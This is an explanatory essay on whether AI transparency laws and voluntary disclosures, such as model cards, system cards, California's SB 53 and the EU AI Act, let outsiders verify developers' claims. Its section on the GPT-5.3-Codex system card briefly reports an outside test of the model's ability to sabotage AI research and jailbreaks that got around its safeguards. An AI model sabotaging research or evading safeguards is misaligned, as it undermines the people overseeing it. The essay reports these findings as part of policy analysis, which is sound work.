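# What AI transparency requirements let outsiders verify

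## What disclosure, comprehension and verification each require

AI transparency requirements are the laws and voluntary practices under which AI developers publish information about their systems or give it to regulators, auditors, researchers and customers. The European Union's AI Act and the California law AB 2013, for example, both require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train certain models, and many companies voluntarily publish reports on their models. Supporters hope this openness will protect the public and keep developers honest. That depends partly on whether outsiders, meaning anyone the developer does not employ, can use the information to check the developer's claims.

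Suppose the developer of a language model, a program that learns to write from a very large collection of text, tells a novelist, "This model was not trained on your book." This is disclosure, which means publishing or handing over information about an AI system, and in this case it takes almost no effort. The novelist then has to work out what the statement implies for a decision she faces, such as whether to hire a lawyer. She needs to know whether "trained" includes later rounds of training that adjust a finished model, and whether "your book" includes a translation or the long extracts on a fan site. Understanding these implications is comprehension, and she can understand all of this without learning whether the statement is true. To learn that, she needs verification, which is a check by someone other than whoever made the claim that would come out differently if the claim were false.

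The novelist can give the model the opening of her novel and see whether it continues, but the result won't be conclusive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of three fallacies in disclosure rules, notes that a model can retain a text without reproducing it on request, and can also produce a passage word for word that never appeared in its training data. A long recitation would be evidence that the developer used the novel, but a failure to recite it would not show that the novel was left out. Searching the training data would be much more conclusive, provided the novelist could be sure she had all of it. If the developer runs the search and reports the answer, she still has to take the developer's word for it.

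### What developers can disclose

Policy writers often call the things that developers hand over artifacts. The main ones are these:

- A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits.
- A system card is a longer report, often over a hundred pages, that a developer issues with a major model and that deals mostly with safety tests.
- A data card, or datasheet, is a structured document on a dataset's origin, contents and processing.
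- Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write to train a model or to run the service around it.
- Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the layout of the calculations), make up a trained model.
- A dataset is the collection of text, images or other records on which a developer trains or tests a model.
- Test results are the scores, and sometimes the full answers, that a model produces on a fixed set of tasks.
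- Logs are records of a system's running, such as what users typed and what they got back.
- An audit report gives the findings of an audit, which is an examination of a system or company against stated questions or criteria by someone who did not build it.

Usage of the term "system card" varies. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), reserves it for an account of how several models work together on one task.

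Outsiders can also receive access to the system itself. Black-box access lets them only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Auditors may also be given access to internal files, staff and premises.

### Three questions about any check

Whether an artifact lets an outsider verify a particular claim comes down to three questions.

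1. Would the check come out differently if the claim were false? A search of the complete training data for the novel would. Reading a published summary of that data would not, because a developer who had used the book could publish exactly the same summary.
2. Is the artifact that of the system actually in use? A company may release the weights of one version and serve customers another, or change the model a month after an auditor has gone home.
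3. Does the outsider have the skill, time, money and legal right to check and to publish? A training set may be far too large for one person to search without specialist tools, and a contract may forbid the person who does search it from telling anyone the result.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the outsider has only the developer's word. The answers depend on both the claim and the artifact, so an outsider may be able to use a dataset to check whether it contains a particular novel but not whether the company paid its data workers fairly.

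### Openness and deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished openness from checking two decades before AI disclosure laws existed. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that transparency destroys secrecy but not necessarily deception, which is what damages trust. Publication may even encourage deception, because people who know that their words will become public have a reason to "massage the truth". She gave the example of employers who write bland references.

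In her view, people can place trust well when they can trace a specific statement to a specific source and then run some checks on that source. Agreement among many sources does not count, because they borrow from one another. She applied the same standard to informed consent, arguing that people should receive information whose accuracy they can test for themselves, and that a large amount of material they cannot test is no substitute.

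She observed that public trust seemed to have receded as transparency advanced. This does little to show that transparency causes mistrust, because she had argued in the same lectures that opinion polls are poor evidence of how far people really trust anyone. Her distinction between exposing information and making it checkable does not depend on that observation.

Ten years later O'Neill sat on the working group for the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by Britain's national academy of science on sharing research data. The group judged that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se" and proposed a standard of "intelligent openness" with four parts. Data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them. They must be intelligible to those who wish to scrutinise them, so different audiences need different explanations. They must be assessable,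 so that a recipient can judge whether a claim rests on evidence or speculation, how competent its makers are, who paid for the work and what interests those people have. And they must be usable, so that others can reuse them, often for their own purposes.

Accessibility belongs to disclosure and intelligibility to comprehension. Assessability and usability come closer to verification, but the Royal Society defines assessability largely as a judgment about the people making the claim. A reader can learn that a competent team with no conflict of interest produced a result and still have no way to test it. Usability helps more with verification because someone who can rerun an analysis can get a different answer.

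One of the Royal Society's own examples shows the difference. In September 2011 the physicists of the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. They released the result in unusual detail and invited scrutiny. More than 200 papers tried to explain or debunk it, and many focused on how the team had timed the flight. In February 2012 the team announced two possible faults, a bad fibre-optic cable and a problem in the master clock. By June, measurements with four separate instruments at Gran Sasso had found that neutrinos did not travel faster than light. The Royal Society rightly presents this as a success for openness, but readers of the data could only suspect the timing. People with access to the equipment found the bad cable, and it took new measurements to settle the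 question.

Intelligent openness is also expensive. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a UK government blog post by a member of the study group, put the cost of properly preparing data for scrutiny and reuse at 1 to 10 percent of research funding. A company that is required only to publish can skip most of that work.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that looking inside a system is the right aim. They describe a common line of reasoning, that observing a system produces insight, which produces the knowledge needed to govern it, and they list ten ways it can fail. An organisation can hide the one damaging record in hundreds of reams of paper. Exposure may change nothing if the people exposed have no reason to fear it. Engineers with complete access to an image-recognition system have been unable to say why it mislabelled people's faces. Their point about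 time bears most directly on verification. Even the full code, training data and test data would give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing, and some of what an algorithm computes exists briefly in memory and leaves no record to disclose. They conclude that overseers should look across the whole arrangement of software, staff, users and institutions.

That is sound advice for someone trying to govern a system, who needs to know how it behaves among the people who use it, but it seems too pessimistic about narrower claims. The novelist can learn whether a file containing her book was in the training set without understanding the model or the company.

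### Why disclosure laws fail, and when they work

Lawmakers had decades of experience with compulsory disclosure before they turned to AI. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the harshest critique of it. The paper covers only rules that make a specialist give a layperson standard information, such as loan terms, surgical risks or the small print of a contract, so that the layperson can choose well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They then surveyed the empirical literature and concluded that the technique regularly fails, because it depends on a long series of unlikely achievements. Lawmakers must pick the right information, disclosers must assemble and present it faithfully, and recipients must notice it, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not deny that information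 sometimes helps people.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a book summary, argues that simplifying the forms has not made mandated disclosure work. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested new mortgage disclosures and produced a form that did well in its trials. At closing, however, the borrower receives it with about fifty others, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. Every lawmaker who requires a disclosure uses some of the borrower's limited attention, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total.

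Nearly all of this critique concerns comprehension. The borrower cannot absorb fifty forms, even if every one is true. An auditor testing one claim has a single question and perhaps months to answer it. The critique therefore counts heavily against AI disclosures meant to guide ordinary users, and much less against material meant for a specialist who will test it. It is disputed even for the kinds of disclosure it was written about. *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, argues that the book overreaches and passes over many situations in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work.

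*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) tries to identify the situations in which disclosure works. It describes an "action cycle" in which a company discloses information, users take it in and change what they do, and the company notices and changes its own conduct. A disclosure law can set off this cycle and still miss its aim. For example, shoppers who read the label on a packet of cookies may switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat.

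In their analysis, users act on new information when it helps them achieve something they want, it fits the way they already make decisions, and they can relate it to the choice in front of them. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do badly on the third condition. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents, and a worker who understood everything might still have no way to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

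In a later article, *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) also say that governments should look for another tool where no agreed measures exist, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the agency in charge lacks the capacity to oversee the scheme. They warn that partial disclosure can make things worse. For example, hospitals that must report only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others or discourage the admission of high-risk patients.

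They also report that disclosure can work even when hardly anyone reads it. Some chemical companies that had to publish their toxic emissions cut those emissions before the press or the public had reacted. This kind of disclosure changes conduct because managers expect somebody to look. It presumably works less well if they also think nobody could catch a false figure.

### Nutrition labels and restaurant grades

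Advocates of AI transparency often cite the US nutrition label as a model. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. Such errors should be easy to detect, because a chemist can buy the same product that people eat, measure its vitamin C and compare the result with the label. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

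Shen and colleagues take these figures from the law professor Lisa Heinzerling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), she partly blames faulty regulation for the gap between Americans' interest in food and their knowledge of how unhealthy it is. The 48 percent covers two vitamins in one year, and doesn't show how far off the labels were or whether they improved. When an agency stops sampling, it also stops producing the evidence needed to answer such questions. Private parties do little to make up for this. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a false label, although competitors do. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

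Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection in their windows. Unlike a food label, which the manufacturer writes, the grade gives the result of a check by a county inspector. The card is also easy to notice and understand, and people see it when they are deciding where to eat. Fung, Graham and Weil open their chapter on what makes transparency work with this example.

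The cards initially appeared to work well. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that they raised inspection scores, made demand sensitive to hygiene and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Citing this work, the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure policies, reports that revenue rose 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and fell 1 percent at C-grade ones. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, but this increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because more lenient inspectors would produce it just as cleaner kitchens would.

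Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, was an early critic of grading. Weil and colleagues cite his 2012 article in the *Yale Law Journal* when they warn that high-stakes disclosure may lead to political attacks on the system or bribes to officials. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, later reran the comparison and reported that the 20 percent fall in hospital admissions disappears with better data and methods. An earlier version of their study, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, describes hospital records from 1983 to 2009, more than five times as much data as in the original study. The team also pointed to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, in Southern California. An outbreak that raised admissions before 1998 and then faded would look like a benefit from the cards in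 a before-and-after comparison.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion but qualified it substantially. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested an explanation under which the cards could still have had an effect. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, were not convinced that one county's grading policy could have caused an immediate 20 percent drop across Southern California.

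On this evidence the health benefit looks doubtful. The comparison with neighbouring counties can best separate an effect of the cards from a regional trend, and Jin and Leslie themselves say it shows no clear effect. The hospital data do not overturn the separate findings on inspection scores and revenue. The original result stood for sixteen years and, according to the Stanford team, persuaded both supporters and critics of disclosure. The researchers who corrected it were able to obtain more hospital records and publish what they found.

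### Can others understand on the public's behalf?

Defenders of AI disclosure can answer the example of the mortgage borrower with her fifty forms by arguing that the public need not read system cards, because journalists, researchers and campaign groups can read them and pass on what matters. Several sources support this argument. Few people could understand the US database of factory emissions, but *Full Disclosure* describes how intermediaries can turn such complex records into messages that others can use. The Royal Society concedes that probably only an expert can judge whether a scientific claim is sound, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, relies on peer review. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article, concludes that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience.

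Ben-Shahar, by contrast, argues that good intermediaries, where they exist, mostly replace mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for products that anyone can buy and take apart. A consumer magazine can test a car without any documents from the manufacturer, and a researcher with black-box access can test how often a chatbot gives wrong answers. The argument fails for facts that only the company holds. Using the finished model cannot establish what was in the training set or whether the authors consented, so an intermediary who wants to check those claims needs access that a developer grants or a law compels.

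O'Neill raises a harder objection. Anyone who relies on an adviser is already trusting the adviser, and so faces the original problem again with a different person. She especially criticized newspapers, which in her view demanded accountability from everyone else but escaped it themselves, and had no duty to show readers their evidence. Weil and colleagues add that third parties may have agendas that conflict with those of the people they claim to represent. A research group that depends on a developer's funding, or on its goodwill for access, has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

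So intermediaries can help the public understand a disclosure, but they can verify it only under certain conditions. A journalist can explain a system card clearly without checking the developer's claims. To check them, she or a researcher working with her needs details that a public summary leaves out. For this reason, NTIA recommends disclosure at several levels of detail, with some information going only to trusted groups or to government. The intermediary also needs assurance that the material describes the system in use, the expertise and money to test it, and permission to publish unfavorable results. O'Neill herself proposed "intelligent accountability," in which institutions report to independent people with the time and experience to assess the evidence.

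If a researcher searches the whole training set under a secrecy agreement and finds no copy of the novel, she has verified the developer's claim for herself, but the novelist still has to rely on her report. Her report is more credible than the developer's if she had nothing to lose by finding a copy and was free to say so. The novelist can judge this only if the terms of her access are public.

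## Model cards and system cards: what they say and how they are used

Journalists and campaign groups who read AI disclosures on the public's behalf usually start with a document that the developer wrote about its own model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested that every released model should come with a one- to two-page record, as a companion to the datasheets that other researchers had proposed for datasets.

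Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides these errors, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges saw that the company hired both women and Black people but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs.

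The proposed card has nine fields:

- Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its license, and an address for questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against, such as running a text classifier on very short passages.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which performance may vary.
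- Metrics: the performance measures and decision thresholds, with the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, why the developer chose them and how it processed them.
- Training data: the same details where possible, though Mitchell and colleagues concede that this "may not be possible to provide in practice".
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each group and each combination of groups.
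- Ethical considerations: for example, whether the model uses sensitive data, which risks the developer foresaw and how it reduced them, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a later study.
- Caveats and recommendations: any remaining warnings and advice.

Model cards were intended for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. One of the proposal's two worked examples was a smile detector trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. An outsider with that model and the test data could repeat the analysis and might get a different result. The proposal allowed companies to withhold private information and proprietary training techniques.

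### From two pages to two hundred

Unlike a smile detector, a modern language model has no short list of uses, so the system cards of 2025 and 2026 deal largely with what a model could do if someone misused it or left it unsupervised. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. It found that OpenAI's material on GPT-5 covered biological risks, cybersecurity, deception, and attacks on the model by several outside testing groups. It found that Anthropic's material on Claude 4.5 also covered attempts to interpret the model's internal workings and an assessment of the model's own welfare. The system card for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, is 212 pages long, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

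The original model card was mainly a guide for people deciding whether to use a model, while the longer system card is largely the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to release. This gives outsiders more reason to check it.

### Five statements from one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied a model that writes and runs code. Its statements vary in how far outsiders can check them, as five examples show.

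OpenAI states that its coding agents have no network access by default. Any user can check this by asking an agent to fetch a web page and seeing whether it loads.

The company also reports a score of 90 percent on CVE-Bench, a public test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. An outsider with black-box access can run the same test, but with some difficulty. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and does not list the six it left out. Counting those six as failures would lower the score to about 77 percent. A bigger problem is that OpenAI monitors customers for signs of hacking and sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. An outsider's low score might therefore reflect these safeguards rather than the model's ability, though a high score would still support OpenAI's figure.

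To check the model's 80 percent score on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks, an outsider would need the networks as well as black-box access to the model. OpenAI built the networks itself and gives only a short description of each. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the model may have failed most of its attempts even at scenarios it passed.

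Apollo Research, an outside testing group, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research when told to. The card gives OpenAI's summary of this work, and other outsiders would need Apollo's tests to repeat it. Apollo examined a "near-final, representative version" of the model, so readers have to trust OpenAI that this version was close enough to the one it released.

OpenAI writes that monitoring of its own staff's use of the model suggests a low propensity for misalignment, meaning behavior that pursues aims the model's developers did not intend. The evidence is in internal logs, so outsiders cannot check the claim unless OpenAI gives them access. Even customers who never see the model misbehave learn little about how it behaved inside the company.

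A careful reader can catch some errors from the document alone. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a Cyber Range scenario called Leaked Token, but the table just above that sentence shows that model failing and GPT-5.2-Codex passing. The overall pass rates match the table, so the sentence is probably wrong. However, this check only compares figures within one document, so it would not reveal whether OpenAI had made up the whole table.

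### How complete the documents are

Most model cards contain much less detail than this. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models. The 32,111 that had a card (43 percent) accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card's author had filled in.

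| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well authors document their models. About 85 percent of the environmental sections match the template of two automatic model-building tools, so software probably wrote them. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the author without telling users much about how the model fails.

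Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 more recent Hugging Face cards. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. These rates are much higher than those from 2022, but the earlier study counted every card on the site, so the two are too different to show a trend. The cards were also hard to compare because they had 947 different section names between them, including 97 for usage information.

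The same team then had three language models search for and grade the public documentation of 50 models, for under $3 in total. Developers lost the most marks for gaps in their documentation of deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the best-known survey of large developers, which began in 2023. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a written standard for adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its effects after release. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six.

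The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

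Part of the fall may reflect changes to the survey. The researchers revised many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, including xAI. The previous year's rise, from 37 to 58, also owed much to a change of method that let companies submit information they had not published before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

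The two surveys disagree sharply about xAI, which Mamirov and colleagues rank among the best-documented developers, with a score of about 80 percent. The surveys' different choices of topics probably explain much of the disagreement. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 percent of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, which are the focus of xAI's documentation, while 34 of the index's 100 indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs.

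Both surveys measure whether a company has addressed a topic and are not designed to test whether what it published is true. A company that invented a figure for its training compute could earn the same credit as one that gave the real figure, and both would outscore a company that gave none.

### What readers do with them

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect downloads. They picked 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

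The results were inconsistent. Among 16 models that got their cards in the week of November 14, 2022, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, with no significant change in the comparison group. Among 26 models that got theirs a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group should have accounted for the holiday.

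The trial is therefore weak evidence that cards attract users. It also provides little evidence about whether users understand the cards, since someone may download a model because its card is long without reading past the first paragraph. A card with many errors might have attracted just as many people.

Watchdogs and legislators have also used the documents to check whether companies have kept their promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on April 9 in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits.

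In *Open Letter Background Information*, the campaign group PauseAI used a timeline to compare Google's documents with its commitments. It reported that Google published the first safety report almost a month after the public could use the model. On April 28 Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them, and its later technical reports did not reveal whether governments had taken part. PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of one commitment and explicitly violated another. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that in August of that year 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter making a similar accusation.

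Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. It said these testers include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. PauseAI had found no information about government involvement in the documents, so the pressure may have produced some new information. Google DeepMind did not reveal what the institute had tested or found. Outsiders could see when the model and the card became public, but they could not establish whether the safety checks had been as rigorous as Google said.

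### What California's SB 53 requires

In September 2025 California turned part of this voluntary practice into law. Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The law defines these risks as certain kinds of incident, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

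The act also requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The act does not require companies to publish the test questions or records that a reader would need to repeat an assessment.

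Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, but the public cannot see these summaries. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

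GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how the state is implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The act as passed gives those bodies fairly limited means of verification. It protects employees who report violations, and the retained documents could matter in a lawsuit, but it does not provide for state testing of models. That may change, as the Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, also called for the law to go further, Fortune (2026) reported in August. One expert told the magazine that this might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

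### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The accusation came from comparing the model's system card with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on severe risks. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys such a model internally on a large scale.

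OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests and internal experts had not found this ability in the model, and a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

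The Midas Project seems to have the better reading. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can make in a report on its safeguards, which suggests that the company should have to show low autonomy in the report and cannot use it to skip the report. In OpenAI's favor, the description of the risk is a natural place to look for the purpose of the safeguards.

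Outsiders could not determine from the documents whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This suggests, but does not prove, that GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's definition. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

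Comparing documents this way can show that two statements conflict, but not which one is false, and it will miss a false statement that a company repeats consistently. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI said in the card that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, and SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes and justifies it. A similar release would then be consistent with the framework, even if the model were no safer. Still, an inconsistency can give a regulator grounds to demand records that the public cannot see.

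### Does writing a card discipline its author?

Supporters of model cards can argue that the cards do some good before anyone reads them. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers who had to report results for each group to look for errors they might otherwise have missed. Some chemical companies responded similarly to emissions reporting.

Wan and colleagues report that the 2024 edition of their transparency index led companies to set up internal processes for transparency and to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This shows that outside pressure can make companies disclose more, but not that they built better models as a result. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It explained the mismatch between the release and the framework and promised clearer wording. Drafting the card may have prompted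 staff to compare the two.

The Hugging Face data are less encouraging. An internal study by the company found that authors considered the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write. These sections should make a developer think about how a model could fail, but more than four in five authors left out the limitations section. The employee who wrote the 42 cards for the download trial spent about 40 minutes on each, so it is evidently possible to write a respectable card without running substantial new tests.

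The best sign of discipline in the GPT-5.3-Codex card is that it includes unflattering results. OpenAI reports that hired attackers found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get around a safeguard, and that the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. A company that wanted only an advertisement would have left these out. But OpenAI might have commissioned the same tests even if it had never planned to publish a card. To find out, researchers would need to compare what developers tested before they had to publish with what they test now, and most of those records are inside the companies.

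## The EU AI Act: which document goes to whom

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives public authorities a right to see some of these internal records. It places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use a system professionally. Providers must document a great deal but need to publish very little of it. Most of the documents go to a regulator or a business customer, and each is entitled to different details.

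Suppose a developer trains a language model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool to reject someone. Under the Act, the language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and be built into many products. The ranking tool is a high-risk system because it can seriously affect people's livelihoods. Documents about the model can be demanded by the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The software firm receives a shorter set of these documents. National authorities can demand documents about the tool, and the employer receives instructions for using it. The rejected applicant gets very little of this material.

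### What the model's developer must write down

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give information to firms that want to build the model into their own products.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
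- Publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training summary has to reach the public.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (weights) and license. It must also explain how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Finally, it must state where the training data came from, how it filtered the data, and how much computing power and energy it used.

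The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough that a failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. For these models, the developer must add a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and how the software components fit together.

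The Act is not entirely consistent about test results. Article 53 mentions them for every general-purpose model, but Annex XI lists them only for models with systemic risk. The developer of a model without systemic risk could therefore hand over a file with few test results and argue that it had met the minimum.

The software firm in the example receives the information in Annex XII. This includes much of the same general description, the type and origin of the training data, and practical details such as the maximum input length and the software versions the model works with. The firm has no right under the annex to the figures on computing power and energy, or to the reasons behind the design.

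According to Recital 101, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, such firms need a good understanding of the model both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties. Article 53 therefore adds a general requirement that the information give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The requirement is about understanding, but a firm can also verify some of the information. For example, it can run a thousand old job applications through the model and see whether the results match the developer's description, though this won't show where the training data came from.

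### The Model Documentation Form

Most large developers meet these duties through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still binds them, and they must show in some other way that they comply.

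*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the contents of Annex XII with the part of Annex XI that applies to every model. Boxes beside each item show who may receive it, and the AI Office often gets a more precise answer than anyone else.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
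|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing operations used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Size of the datasets | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Broad sources of data, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
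| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Many of the other answers are short descriptions. The form recommends 400 words on the training process, 300 on how the developer obtained its data and 200 on the reasons for its main design choices. An expert could learn a fair amount from these answers in an hour, but could not tell from the form alone whether any of them were true. The form also has no field for test scores.

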